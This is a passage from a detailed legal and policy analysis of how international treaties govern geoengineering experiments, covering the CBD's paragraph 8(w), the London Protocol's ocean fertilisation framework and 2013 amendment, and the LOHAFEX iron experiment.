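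The main question seems to be whether the balloon test counts as geoengineering, since the paragraph does not apply otherwise. Lawyers try to avoid readings that make words redundant, and the exception for small-scale research would be redundant if "large scale" already kept small tests out of the definition. This favours treating the test as a geoengineering activity and then asking whether the exception covers it. The argument is not conclusive, because negotiators often repeat a point to reassure a nervous delegation.

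The answer then depends mostly on the meaning of "controlled setting". The same reasoning counts against the strictest reading, which would allow only laboratory work. Chalk in a sealed chamber cannot affect biodiversity, so laboratory work needs no exception. So does the reference to Article 3, which concerns damage across borders, because a laboratory test would cause none. The better reading is that some outdoor tests qualify if their effects beyond the border are negligible, and a test with two kilograms of chalk would pass. An opponent can answer that "controlled" must exclude something, and that a plume in high-altitude winds is about as uncontrolled as an experiment can be. I find that answer weaker than the textual argument, but no court or committee has ruled on the question.

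People who follow the convention closely describe the paragraph differently. HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition that campaigns against geoengineering, refers to a moratorium on "all climate geoengineering approaches" and does not mention the research exception, a description that would rule out the balloon flight. Alia Hassan of the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, who attended the 2024 conference, wrote in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (2024) that the 2010 decision "discourages large-scale geoengineering", which would allow the flight. Hassan's description is closer to the text, which contains both the soft verb and the exception.

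Small changes to the facts can change the answer. Two kilograms of iron released into the open Southern Ocean would fall outside the 2008 exception, because the site is not coastal. The same balloon launched from Nevada would be subject to American law and, at most, to an invitation from the convention's parties. A start-up's commercial motive would not disqualify a launch from a member country under the 2010 text, provided the launch was a real scientific study.

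### From Hyderabad to Yerevan

The parties had several chances to settle these questions. At Hyderabad in 2012 they adopted decision XI/20, whose full text is in the CBD's *Climate-related geoengineering*. They reaffirmed 8(w) and listed four definitions of geoengineering, without choosing one. Besides the 2010 footnote, they listed:

- an intervention in the planetary environment "of a nature and scale intended to counteract" climate change, with forest-related activities left out;
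- an older phrase from the IPCC about large-scale manipulation of the planetary environment;
- another IPCC phrase about direct intervention in the Earth's energy balance, which covers solar methods only.

The balloon test would probably fall outside the definition based on intended scale, because its two kilograms of material were not meant to counteract climate change. The exclusion of forests applied only to that definition, so the 2010 footnote, read literally, still covers tree planting.

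The parties also noted in 2012 that no geoengineering approach met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability. They observed that customary law and the rules on impact assessment "would still form an incomplete basis for global regulation". The control system was missing, and they recorded "no common understanding on where such mechanisms would be best placed". They invited one another to report what they had done to carry out 8(w).

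The secretariat requested those reports in November 2013 and February 2015. Five of more than 190 parties answered: Estonia, the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Bolivia. At Cancún in 2016, in decision XIII/14, the CBD parties noted that "very few Parties responded" and invited the others to report. Although the CBD had supposedly stopped research, the parties also called for more cross-disciplinary research and knowledge sharing on the effects of geoengineering and the options for regulating it.

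The 2016 decision passed easily. The convention's scientific advisers had drafted it the year before in a recommendation also titled *Climate-related geoengineering*, and the parties adopted their six points unchanged. Geoengineering Monitor's *UN convention still says no to manipulating the climate* (2016) reported that it was "not a hotly debated topic" in Cancún, because earlier meetings had produced broad agreement.

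The 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, was more contentious. Pacific island states wanted the parties to reaffirm the earlier decisions and record their alarm, according to Fernández Pradel's *COP16* (2024). The final draft, the CBD's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024), opened with a paragraph on "serious and irreversible impacts" and the growth of "uncontrolled geoengineering field experiments". The last plenary deleted it. In *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), ETC Group blames a veto by Saudi Arabia alone and says that the parties had already agreed the paragraph in the negotiating group. Yet the final draft still showed the paragraph in square brackets, which usually means that someone has not accepted the text. ETC Group also has a stake in the issue, so its claim that Saudi Arabia acted alone needs some caution.

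The operative paragraph survived and became decision 16/22. The conference reaffirms the texts of 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2016 and "urges Parties, and encourages other Governments, to ensure their implementation". "Urges" is the strongest verb the parties have used about 8(w), but they are still urging one another to implement an invitation to consider guidance. The new verb helps campaigners who want to embarrass a government, because it implies that a government can fail to carry out 8(w). The words "according to national circumstances and priorities" remain. The parties also repeated the call for reports and extended it to observers and other organisations.

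In a separate Cali decision, *Conservation and sustainable use of marine and coastal biodiversity* (2024), the parties to the CBD reaffirmed decision X/33 in a passage about coral bleaching. ETC Group reads this as a warning against brightening clouds to shade reefs. That reading goes too far, because X/33 is a long decision mostly about other things and the passage does not mention geoengineering. An annex to the 2024 decision does identify a need to better understand geoengineering's effects on marine life.

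The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026 and approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). They seem to have left the rule on geoengineering unchanged. A year earlier, a CBD draft of the climate decision had reaffirmed paragraph 8 of X/33 and the Cali paragraph on implementation, but only in its opening recitals. Fernández Pradel (2025) noted in *CBD*, a report on the advisers' meeting in Panama, that campaigners had asked for stronger language on precaution but the parties had only recalled the old decisions.

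Marine biodiversity offered a second opportunity to address geoengineering. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026), the marine recommendation that the advisers sent to Yerevan deals with ecologically significant sea areas and the high seas. Neither that account nor the Convention's own announcement of the results mentions geoengineering. Eight days after the conference closed, HOME Alliance asked climate negotiators to uphold the "long-standing and repeatedly reaffirmed" moratorium, and its list of demands cited no new commitment from Yerevan.

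### What the wording bought and what it cost

The soft verb and the exception for research won the agreement of 193 members in 2010, at a meeting that 112 environment ministers attended. A flat prohibition would probably not have passed. States with research programmes could accept 8(w) because it left their scientists free to work, and states that feared the technology could accept it because it began with the strong word "Ensure".

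The wording also lasted, because negotiators treat previously agreed language as safe, and a government that objects to repeating it has to explain what has changed. Even Saudi Arabia, which opposed any mention of moratoriums in Nairobi in early 2024, allowed the 2010 paragraph to be repeated with a stronger verb in Cali eight months later. By ETC Group's account, it objected instead to the new sentence about harm.

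The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity have never agreed a voting rule for matters of substance, so they need consensus to clarify a text as well as to adopt it. Any one of them can therefore block a definition of "small scale". The secretariat can collect reports but cannot judge them. The convention's dispute procedure covers disagreements about the convention itself and would be hard to apply to non-binding guidance. A government that approves a balloon test therefore decides for itself whether the test counts as small scale.

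The parties could have avoided some of these problems. A limit in kilograms would have been easier to apply than "small scale", though each technique would have needed a different limit, and the 2012 list of definitions suggests the parties would have struggled to agree on the figures. Reporting would have been easier to fix. In 2010 the parties could have asked for advance notice of each outdoor experiment, which would have kept other governments informed without forbidding anything. Instead, they waited two years and then asked for general accounts of "measures undertaken", which a government with no experiments on its territory had little reason to send. With only five replies, nobody could tell whether the parties that did not reply had complied, had ignored the text or had nothing to report.

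## Defining the research that may go ahead: the London assessment framework

Like the CBD's parties, the parties to the London Convention and London Protocol leave the decision on each experiment to governments, but they also adopted about twenty pages on how to make it, two weeks before the Nagoya text. An ocean fertilisation project can go ahead if it is "legitimate scientific research", which a national authority decides by checking its scientific quality, funding and environmental risk. The project's size alone does not determine whether it is allowed.

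### How a dumping treaty came to cover experiments

The London treaties exist to stop ships from dumping waste, and their parties took up ocean fertilisation because Planktos planned to spread iron near the Galápagos. In 2007 the United States, Greenpeace and the conservation union IUCN submitted papers on the plan to the treaties' scientific advisers, according to *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*, a history from the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency that hosts both treaties. The advisers met in Spain that June and issued a statement of concern, warning that iron fertilisation as commercial carbon storage carried environmental risks and lacked evidence that it worked, as ETC Group's *Intergovernmental scientific body fires shot across geoengineer's bow* (2007) reported. In November the parties endorsed the statement and took the view that large-scale fertilisation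 was not justified given what was then known.

The parties still needed a legal argument for covering experiments, because dumping means deliberate disposal, and a scientist who adds iron to feed plankton is not trying to get rid of it. Both treaties exempt matter placed in the sea for a purpose other than mere disposal, unless the placement is contrary to the treaty's aims. In October 2008 the parties built on that proviso in resolution LC-LP.1. Vivian and Del Savio (2024) explain in *The London Convention and Protocol* that legitimate scientific research counts as placement, which is allowed, while any other fertilisation is contrary to the aims and loses the exemption. This let the parties cover experiments without amending either treaty.

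The consequences of failing the test depend on the treaty. Parties to the Protocol may permit dumping only of materials on a short list, which does not include iron for plankton. The older Convention instead lists banned materials. Iron sulphate is not among them, so a case against a project would have to rest on the general aim of protecting marine life. Under both treaties, the weak point is that the resolution treating research that fails the test as dumping is not binding. A government could reject that interpretation, allow a commercial project and deny that it had broken any treaty, although it would have to explain why its delegates had accepted the resolution.

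The parties did not limit the size of research or confine it to coastal waters, although a UNEP representative had reported the wording of the CBD's coastal limit to the same meeting. They asked their scientific advisers to write an assessment framework and urged governments to use "utmost caution and the best available guidance" until it was ready.

### The test of scientific character

The parties adopted the framework on 14 October 2010, and IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2* (2010) contains the full text. A national authority runs the whole assessment, and no international body approves or refuses experiments. If several countries are connected to one experiment, through the ship's flag, the port where the crew loads the iron, the site, the money or the scientists, they should consult each other and choose a lead. If the site lies within one party's jurisdiction, that party leads.

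The authority first decides whether the proposal is ocean fertilisation at all. It is if the main intention is to make plankton and other marine plants grow, whether the sponsor wants to store carbon or feed salmon. Ordinary fish farming and artificial reefs do not count. The authority then applies four criteria:

- **A real question.** The experiment must add to scientific knowledge. The applicants state their hypotheses, methods, scale and location, and justify why no other method could give the answer.
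- **No economic influence.** Economic interests should not shape the design, conduct or outcome, and nobody should gain financially from the experiment directly. Payment for services is allowed, and so is later income from a patented technology.
- **Peer review.** Other scientists review the proposal, and the authority takes their findings into account. If it approves the project, it publishes the outcome of the review.
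- **Publication.** The applicants commit themselves to publishing in peer-reviewed journals and to releasing their data by a set date.

A proposal that fails any of these criteria cannot proceed as it stands, but it can be revised. Small experiments are not exempt, and IMO's short guide, *Assessment Framework*, describes the absence of a threshold as important. The authority may ask for less detail when a proposal is modest.

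### The environmental assessment

The authority next examines the environmental risk, in six stages:

1. **Problem formulation.** The applicants describe the project, including who pays for it, how much material they will release and where. They also write an "impact hypothesis", a short statement of the consequences they expect.
2. **Site selection.** They explain why the site suits the question and keeps harm low, and they describe its currents, chemistry and marine life. The description has to cover the whole region where detectable changes might occur, because the patch will drift.
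3. **Exposure.** They estimate where the added substances will go and what will become of them.
4. **Effects.** They consider toxic blooms, loss of oxygen, production of other greenhouse gases such as nitrous oxide, and "nutrient robbing", in which the bloom uses up nutrients that would have fed life downstream.
5. **Risk characterisation.** For each thing worth protecting, such as a fishery, assessors combine the likelihood of harm with its severity in a grid. A probable, moderate harm counts as a high risk, and an improbable, mild one as a low risk.
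6. **Risk management.** The authority attaches conditions, which may restrict the season, the distance from sensitive areas or the dose. It also needs a monitoring plan and a plan for what to do if the impact hypothesis turns out to be wrong.

The drafters expected the fifth stage's estimates of likelihood and severity to be "at best, semi-quantitative", so two competent authorities could place the same project in different boxes of the grid. They also warned that weak effects over a wide area and a long time may do more cumulative damage than a strong effect that is brief and local, which is an argument against judging an experiment by its peak dose.

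### Consultation, decision and monitoring

Before deciding, the authority should consult everyone with a stake and notify any countries the experiment might affect. It should also seek consent from all countries with jurisdiction or in the region of potential impact. The drafters wrote that consent should be "sought", not "obtained", and did not settle what happens if a country refuses, so an authority could record the objection and proceed.

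Approval covers a defined period and area. The authority publishes the assessment when it decides, and sends the authorisation to the treaties' secretariat and to the countries concerned. If the risks or uncertainties are unacceptably high, the authority should reject the project or ask for a revision. Such a project is not legitimate research, and going ahead with it would count as dumping. Neither an applicant nor an objecting country can appeal to an international body.

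Refusing experiments because of uncertainty is awkward in a framework for research, since scientists propose them largely because they are uncertain. The remote waters best suited to iron experiments are also poorly surveyed, so a strict authority could justify refusing almost any experiment there. The drafters left each government to decide how much uncertainty to accept, and told it to use "utmost caution".

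During the experiment, the team checks that it is keeping to the conditions and that the effects match the impact hypothesis. The authority can change or revoke its approval based on the results. This matters most for projects with repeated releases, because the team can cancel the next dose of iron but can't remove what is already in the sea. The team reports any impacts through the secretariat, which shares them with the other parties.

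Geoengineering Politics' *LC/LP Agrees on Ocean Fertilization Assessment Framework* (2010), a comment written days after the adoption, suggested that the framework supplied the scientific basis the CBD had required before ending its 2008 pause. It noted that the CBD also wanted an effective governance mechanism. The London parties did not think they had built one, and in the resolution that adopted the framework they promised to keep working towards a "global, transparent, and effective" control mechanism, repeating the CBD's words.

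### LOHAFEX, the experiment that sailed before the framework existed

LOHAFEX was an experiment by the Alfred Wegener Institute, Germany's polar research centre, and India's National Institute of Oceanography. They wanted to fertilise a patch of the Southern Ocean with iron and follow it for weeks to see how much of the resulting plankton bloom would sink. Their ship, the German icebreaker Polarstern, left Cape Town on 7 January 2009, less than ten weeks after the parties adopted LC-LP.1.

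Campaigners protested that the experiment broke the CBD's decision on ocean fertilisation, and the German environment ministry agreed. The ministry was particularly attached to that decision because its minister had chaired the meeting in Bonn where the CBD's parties adopted it. In mid-January the research ministry, which funds the Alfred Wegener Institute, told the scientists to release no iron until outside experts had reviewed the project. Research institutes, including the British Antarctic Survey, reviewed the environmental risk, and lawyers reviewed the treaties. On 26 January the research ministry announced that it saw no scientific or legal objection. The ship was by then near its site and began spreading iron.

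The crew released dissolved iron sulphate over about 300 square kilometres inside a slowly turning eddy, which held the patch together. They added two tonnes of iron and then two more about three weeks later, a total of about 13 kilograms per square kilometre. Press reports at the time put the total at six tonnes. The scientists tracked the patch for 39 days. In February, while they were still at sea, delegates met in London to work on the framework that should have governed the experiment.

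Plankton growth roughly doubled, but the carbon stayed near the surface. Diatoms, the plankton most likely to sink in quantity, need silicic acid for their glassy shells, and the water held very little of it. Other plankton grew instead, and small crustaceans called copepods ate much of the bloom. Traps beneath the patch caught no more sinking carbon than traps outside it. Large parts of the Southern Ocean are also short of silicic acid, so the result is evidence against the idea that iron alone would store much carbon there. Planktos had planned to sell offsets on the assumption that adding iron would store carbon.

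LOHAFEX fell well within the London resolution, because its funding was public, its research question was real, and the parties had allowed research in any part of the sea. The procedure was much weaker. The ministry that approved the experiment had also paid for it, and the German government commissioned its reviews after the ship had sailed, when every day of delay cost money. Under the 2010 framework, the authority would have had to finish the assessment and consultation first.

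LOHAFEX was harder to reconcile with the CBD's exception for coastal waters, because it took place over the deep ocean, hundreds of kilometres from land. Defenders of the experiment replied that "coastal" had no agreed definition and that the plankton in the region included species typical of coasts. This argument is weak, since plankton drift. Their better argument was that the coastal limit made no scientific sense. An expert group convened by UNESCO-IOC, the UN's oceanographic commission, had advised the London scientists in 2008 and objected that the most useful experiments had taken place in the open ocean. Germany followed the London text and set aside the CBD's coastal limit, and no state could take it to court for that because neither text was binding.

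### The same experiment, paid for by carbon credits

A hypothetical company proposes to repeat LOHAFEX with the same ship, the same iron and a similar eddy. It hires experienced oceanographers and funds the voyage by selling carbon credits in advance, promising that the bloom will store carbon. The comparison below applies the 2010 criteria to both projects, although LOHAFEX predates them.

| Requirement | LOHAFEX | The company's project |
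|---|---|---|
| A question that needs an experiment | Met: how much of a bloom sinks in this kind of water | Probably met, since the oceanographers can ask the same question |
| No economic influence or direct gain | Met: public money from Germany and India | Failed: the company earns money from the experiment's expected outcome |
| Peer review | Partly met: outside reviews came after the ship had sailed | The company could meet it |
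| Publication | Met, including the disappointing result | The company could promise it, though investors may resist |
| Acceptable environmental risk | Reviewers found no serious risk | The same risk, but the authority never gets that far |
| Consultation and consent | Weak: the dispute broke out during the voyage | The authority never gets that far |

The company fails at the first stage, although its project would affect the sea in the same way. The rule makes more sense as a way to protect the science than as a way to protect plankton alone. A company that sells credits earns more if it fertilises a larger area and reports more stored carbon. After a bloom like the one in LOHAFEX, it would have a strong reason to publicise the doubled growth and very little reason to pay for the traps that caught nothing extra.

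The company could, however, revise its proposal by cancelling the credit sales, raising the same money from investors and patenting its delivery method. It would then have no direct gain, because future income from patents does not count against it. The authority would still have to decide whether economic interests influence the design. A strict reading of that condition rules out almost any start-up, because a firm designs its trials to show investors that the product works, while a loose reading rules out little more than the credits. The framework gives no guidance on which reading is right, and two national authorities could reasonably disagree.

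### The revision under discussion

The parties have been arguing over that condition because more companies now want to work at sea. In Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR*, climate lawyer Romany Webb describes how the parties split at the 2024 meeting over firms that fund marine carbon removal by selling credits. The German delegation said commercial deployment was "not justifiable" while the techniques were at such an early stage. The United States had just published a research strategy in which private funding "plays a key role", and its delegates wanted any new resolution to avoid prejudging later non-research uses.

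In 2023 the parties extended the idea of legitimate research beyond fertilisation. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* (2023) reports their statement that four other kinds of marine geoengineering should be deferred unless they were legitimate scientific research. One of the four is marine cloud brightening, so the concept now applies to a form of solar geoengineering, though only through a statement.

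By 2025 the advisers had a draft revision of the 2010 framework, along with draft frameworks for adding alkaline material to seawater, sinking seaweed and other plant matter, and making the sea or the clouds above it more reflective. In IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, issued after that year's meeting, the parties asked working groups to clarify how governments should apply all these drafts and to report in 2026 with a proposed way forward. They also asked for a common interpretation of the ban on economic influence and direct gain. The report is due in October 2026, according to IMO's *Marine geoengineering* page.

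Even the standing of the original resolutions has become uncertain. When the parties adopted the binding amendment of 2013, they reaffirmed that both resolutions "continue to apply for all Contracting Parties" until it took effect, according to the text published by IMO. The draft resolution attached to the London Convention/London Protocol's *Progress report from the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering* (2024) gives two alternatives in square brackets: the resolutions either "apply" to the Convention's parties or merely "remain relevant" to them, a weaker wording that would suit companies better.

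National law can be stricter than the framework. Germany bans all marine geoengineering except fertilisation for research, but it is revising the law to allow more research, according to the *Feeder Report 2026 Marine Geoengineering* (2026) from OSPAR, the body that protects the north-east Atlantic. For now, a German scientist can apply to repeat the LOHAFEX fertilisation experiment but not to test alkaline rock, because the parties regulated fertilisation first.

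### Purpose and quality, or size?

A test of purpose and quality has advantages over a limit on size. It excludes small commercial trials that a size limit would allow, and badly designed experiments that would disturb the sea without producing useful knowledge. It also allows studies large enough to be informative. Small patches mix with the water around them, which makes any effect hard to measure, so a tight size limit could lead to a series of harmless but uninformative trials. LOHAFEX was large enough to show that the carbon did not sink.

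The result of the test depends heavily on who applies it. An authority has to judge a project's purpose mostly from what the applicants write, and scientists are practised at writing persuasive proposals. The non-use agreement on solar geoengineering would face the same difficulty. The risk of misjudgment is greater when the authority also sponsors the research, as the German research ministry did in 2009. Peer reviewers from other countries would help, but the framework recommends them only "where appropriate".

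The other weakness is that the framework sets no limit on the size of an experiment, although at some scale even a well-instrumented experiment becomes deployment. A rigorous proposal to fertilise 30,000 square kilometres, a hundred times the area of LOHAFEX, would meet the four scientific criteria if the scientists could justify the scale. Only the environmental assessment could then stop it, and a single government would carry that out.

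Project size would be more useful for determining who reviews a proposal. The parties could keep the present test for every project and add a threshold, set by the quantity of iron or the area, above which their joint scientific advisers must review the proposal before the national authority rules on it. A small university study would then be reviewed only by its own government, while a project as large as the one Planktos planned would also be reviewed by scientists its sponsors did not choose. Under the 2010 framework, a government planning either kind of project must inform the secretariat but does not have to wait for an answer.

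## Turning a resolution into binding treaty law: the 2013 London Protocol amendment

The parties adopted the 2010 framework by resolution, so a government that ignored it would break no treaty. On 18 October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol tried to give the rule legal force by amending the treaty. A company had spread iron off western Canada the year before without passing the kind of assessment the framework calls for, and Vivian and Del Savio count that release among the influences on the amendment. The amendment binds no state until 37 have accepted it, and nine had done so by October 2025.

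### A prohibition, a list and a test

The amendment, in IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013), adds an article and two annexes to the Protocol. Under Article 6bis, a party "shall not allow" anyone to place matter in the sea from a ship, aircraft or platform for a marine geoengineering activity listed in Annex 4, unless the entry allows permits. Annex 4 lists only ocean fertilisation, and a government may consider a permit only for a project it has assessed as legitimate scientific research. Annex 5 sets the general test for listed activities. It repeats the 2010 criteria for research, including the ban on economic influence, and requires applicants to have the money for the whole programme before they begin.

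The amendment defines marine geoengineering as a deliberate, potentially harmful intervention in the sea "to manipulate natural processes", whether or not the aim is to counter climate change.

Suppose a research institute wanted to repeat LOHAFEX, the 2009 German-Indian iron experiment, once the amendment was in force. Officials would no longer have to settle the 2008 question of whether iron is dumped or merely placed, because Article 6bis replaces the ordinary dumping prohibition for listed activities. The government would need a law or regulation under which to issue permits. If the permitting authority did not have enough information to assess the likely effects, it would have to ask for more or refuse the permit. If the government let the ship sail without a permit, it would breach the treaty, and another party could take the dispute to arbitration.

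Under the amendment, the national authority would still decide, and affected countries would still have no veto. Governments "should consider" advice from independent international experts, but they need not follow it. The parties promised in 2013 to make arrangements for that advice, but they did not approve the forms for nominating experts until 2024.

The amendment would give the 2010 framework legal weight indirectly. Article 6bis obliges governments to take into account any specific framework the parties have adopted for an activity, and the 2013 resolution names the 2010 text as the one for fertilisation. The parties could therefore change what governments must consider by revising the twenty-page framework through an ordinary decision, without another round of ratification. That flexibility comes with a weak obligation, because an authority that must only "take into account" the framework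 can depart from it if it gives reasons.

### What the list leaves out

Article 6bis prohibits only marine geoengineering activities "listed in annex 4". As Romany Webb points out in the Columbia Law School analysis, an unlisted activity falls outside the amendment. Annex 4 is often described the other way round. IMO's website calls it a "positive list" of geoengineering methods and says that only those proven safe may proceed. Vivian and Del Savio also write that the amendment prohibits marine geoengineering unless it is listed and permitted. Under a rule like that, a newly invented technique would be forbidden until the parties approved it.

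A company that wanted to spread crushed alkaline rock from a ship would therefore face only the older rules. Governments have to decide case by case whether such a release counts as dumping, as they did for iron before 2008.

The article also covers only matter placed in the sea from ships, aircraft and structures at sea. In Halifax Harbour, Planetary Technologies has been adding an alkaline hydroxide to the water through a pipe from the shore. Canada told the other parties that its law on disposal at sea did not apply to the trial, according to the London Convention and London Protocol's *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting* (2024). Listing alkalinity enhancement in Annex 4 would not change that, because the outfall is on land.

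### One slow step, then quick ones

The drafters expected to add to the list later, and the Protocol has a fast procedure for changing an annex. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt a change, and after 100 days it binds every party except those that have declared they cannot accept it.

Unlike with an annex, a party that stays silent on a change to an article is treated as refusing it. The parties had to amend an article in 2013 because the exemption for placing matter in the sea is in an article, which an annex cannot override. The record of the two London treaties shows how much it matters whether silence counts as acceptance or refusal.

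| Change | Adopted | Silence counts as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute settlement, London Convention | 1978 | Refusal | 20 acceptances, none since 1996; never in force |
| Storing carbon dioxide under the seabed (annex) | November 2006 | Consent | In force in February 2007 |
| Exporting carbon dioxide for storage (article) | October 2009 | Refusal | 16 acceptances by December 2025; not in force |
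| Marine geoengineering (article and new annexes) | October 2013 | Refusal | 9 acceptances by October 2025; not in force |
| Ending the dumping of sewage sludge (annex) | October 2022 | Consent | In force in January 2023 for all but three parties |

Another advantage of the fast route is that a single objector cannot block a change to an annex of the London Protocol, whereas one objector can block a decision of the Convention on Biological Diversity. When the parties could not reach consensus on the 2006 change, they voted, with 12 in favour and 5 abstaining, and the new rule took effect for everyone a hundred days later.

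Governments that accepted the 2013 amendment were thus agreeing to one slow change that would let later ones happen quickly. If the amendment were in force, a two-thirds vote in the autumn could add a technique to the list and bind most parties by the following winter. But under the Protocol, a new annex cannot take effect before the article it depends on, so Annex 4 cannot apply until Article 6bis enters into force.

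The fast route also lets parties opt out of each new listing, which weakens it as a restraint. Parties with companies eager to use a technique have the strongest reason to opt out. In 2022 the opt-outs did little harm. Finland, for example, already banned sludge dumping in its waters and was only waiting for its parliament to approve the change. But a state that hosted a carbon removal industry might opt out permanently.

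### Counting to 37

The amendment takes effect on the sixtieth day after two-thirds of the parties have accepted it, according to IMO's *Notification of amendments to the LP 1996* (2013). The Protocol had 55 parties at the 2024 and 2025 meetings, so 37 acceptances are required.

The number of acceptances required rises as more countries join the treaty. When Solomon Islands became the 55th party in September 2024, the requirement went from 36 to 37. Thailand has been preparing to join, and a 56th party would raise it to 38. The parties want more members as well as more acceptances, but each new member that does not accept the amendment can delay its entry into force.

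The United Kingdom was the first country to accept the amendment, on 24 June 2016 (Maritime Logistics Professional, *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments*, 2016). Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Estonia and Germany had followed, in that order, by October 2023. Australia announced its acceptance at the meeting that opened in late October 2024. Croatia and Denmark had accepted by the meeting a year later (Tim Dixon, *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, 2025; Dixon works for IEAGHG, a carbon capture research programme that sends observers to these meetings). Eight of the nine countries are European. In June 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database still showed no date for the amendment's entry into force (*Amendment to the 1996 Protocol*).

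Nine states have accepted the amendment in twelve years, and at that rate the other 28 acceptances needed for it to enter into force would take until the 2060s. The pace has picked up recently, with three of the nine acceptances coming within about a year. If three more states accepted every year, the amendment would enter into force around 2035, 28 years after the advisers issued their statement of concern about Planktos.

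Governments that accept the amendment do not always apply it at home before it enters into force. Australia has written the amendment into its law, but its delegation said in 2024 that the changes would take effect only once the amendment was in force. Until then, Australia authorises marine research through other schemes. Germany's stricter national law already applies, which shows that a government does not have to wait for the other 36.

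### The shortcut for exporting carbon dioxide

The 2009 amendment also stalled, but the parties found a way around the problem. The Protocol forbids exporting waste for dumping at sea. Since 2006 countries have been able to store carbon dioxide in rock beneath the seabed, but the export ban kept those without suitable rock from shipping theirs to a neighbour. *Resolution LP.3(4)* (2009) amended the ban to allow such exports if the countries concerned had an agreement. Ten years later only six parties had accepted the amendment.

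In October 2019 the parties agreed that states could apply the amendment provisionally. Vivian and Del Savio trace this to Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general treaty on treaties, which allows states to apply a rule before it enters into force if they agree. To do this, a government deposits a declaration with IMO and then makes an arrangement with the country at the other end of the pipeline or shipping route. By October 2025 twelve governments had deposited declarations and ten bilateral agreements were in place. Northern Lights, a Norwegian storage project, was operating, and Dixon says provisional application enabled it.

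States ratified the export amendment faster after the 2019 decision allowed them to apply it provisionally. Ten parties have accepted it since then, against six in the decade before. The most recent was Japan, on 16 December 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, under *Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol*. Provisional application may not have caused the increase, since European governments were planning storage projects in those years and would have wanted the amendment anyway. But it evidently did not remove the motive to ratify.

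The Dutch record for the geoengineering amendment shows no provisional application, and the official report of the 2024 debate contains no proposal for it. The likeliest reason is that the geoengineering amendment restricts activity, whereas the export amendment permits it. Norway and Belgium benefit from applying the export amendment between themselves even if no other country joins them, because the shipment would otherwise be illegal. A state that wants to stop commercial ocean fertilisation gains much less from a provisional treaty rule, because it can already stop its own companies by national law and its declaration would not bind a state that wanted the business.

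Under provisional application, the nine states would still owe one another the permit system, the Annex 5 test and the consultations, and a government could not drop them after an election without notifying the others. Australia might be able to start its permit scheme early. But a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to ratify. Although easy exit matters little when a treaty permits something, it is a serious defect in a prohibition, because the state most likely to leave is the one that has just received an attractive proposal for the prohibited activity.

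### Why so few states have accepted

Eight of the nine states that accepted the geoengineering amendment have also accepted the export amendment. Germany was the exception in 2025 and was preparing to ratify it. Belgium, France, Iran, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland have accepted only the export amendment. Officials in these eight states had already taken one amendment to the treaty through their national procedures and could presumably have done so again, but most seem not to have thought it worth the effort.

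Switzerland is the clearest case of a government treating the export amendment as more urgent than the 2013 amendment. It has no coast, and its delegation called the export amendment "an absolute necessity" for storing Swiss carbon dioxide. The delegation reported that it was still considering the 2013 amendment, even though its government twice asked the UN Environment Assembly to act on geoengineering. Governments have little reason to hurry when the only listed technique is ocean fertilisation, which few people currently propose to use commercially. States can ratify ocean treaties much faster when they want to. The 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas received the sixty ratifications it needed to enter into force in just over two years.

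For poorer parties, the obstacle may be the work of accepting the amendment. Nigeria's delegation cited limited capacity and language barriers. South Africa wants to bring all four amendments since 2006 into its law in one revision, which is sensible but means they must all wait until the slowest part is ready. Slow acceptance is also an old problem in these treaties, as the fate of the 1978 amendment shows, so geoengineering can't be the only cause.

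Governments can comfortably delay ratifying the amendment because the existing resolutions remain in place until it takes effect. An official can truthfully tell a minister that ratifying would change little. Some applicants already use the new rules. A Canadian institute that wants to test alkalinity enhancement has given its government a draft outline of an assessment based on Annex 5, although Canada has not accepted the amendment and Annex 4 does not list the technique.

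The resolutions' effectiveness depends on whether governments feel bound by them, and the 2024 debate showed that governments disagree about this. When a legal working group proposed a new resolution on how the treaties apply to other techniques, Japan replied that resolutions are not legally binding. It objected to the verb "agree" in the draft because the word could imply an obligation, which it said should be created by an amendment that states then accept. The British delegation also had doubts about the draft, but for the opposite reason. It described a resolution as "a binding document" and thought the parties should settle their definitions first. Japan's legal view is the more orthodox. On that view, the resolutions are a poor substitute for the amendment, which Japan has not accepted.

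Commercial interest in marine carbon removal does not explain well why states have been slow to accept the amendment. Companies were not pressing hard for access to the sea in the years after 2013, when acceptances were slowest. The United Kingdom, which told the 2024 meeting that it supported "legitimate innovation" in marine technology, was the first state to accept. Acceptances have come faster as the industry has grown, possibly because ministries now receive applications and want a rule to apply to them.

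Commercial and scientific interest seems to affect what rules come next. Before the 2024 meeting, Ocean Visions, a network of non-governmental organisations, published a statement urging the parties not to adopt the draft resolution or take further regulatory decisions on marine carbon removal. The first version gave the impression that more than 400 scientists had signed it. Several German and Canadian scientists on the list then announced that they had not, and Ocean Visions revised the statement. Some delegations replied that the draft would not burden research in the way the statement claimed. The meeting did not adopt the draft, though the British, American and Japanese reservations would probably have stopped it even without the statement.

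The last explanation is that some states cannot accept the amendment without first joining the Protocol. In 2024 the Convention had 87 parties and the Protocol 55, and 101 states belonged to one or both, so 46 states, including the United States, belonged only to the older Convention. If the amendment entered into force with 37 acceptances, it would bind fewer than one in five of the world's states. A government may reasonably ask why it should restrict its own scientists when a ship can sail under the flag of a state that is not bound. But few states have the necessary ships and oceanographers, and several of them have already accepted.

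### Adding techniques to a list that is not in force

In 2022 the parties' scientific advisers proposed four more techniques for Annex 4. By 2023 the legal group had agreed that some forms of alkalinity enhancement, plant sinking and sea-surface brightening met the amendment's definition and fell within the Protocol. It has not agreed on marine cloud brightening, which the United Kingdom thinks the London treaties do not cover.

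It is therefore unclear how to extend an annex that has no legal effect yet. The legal group brought three options to the 2024 meeting, and each had critics.

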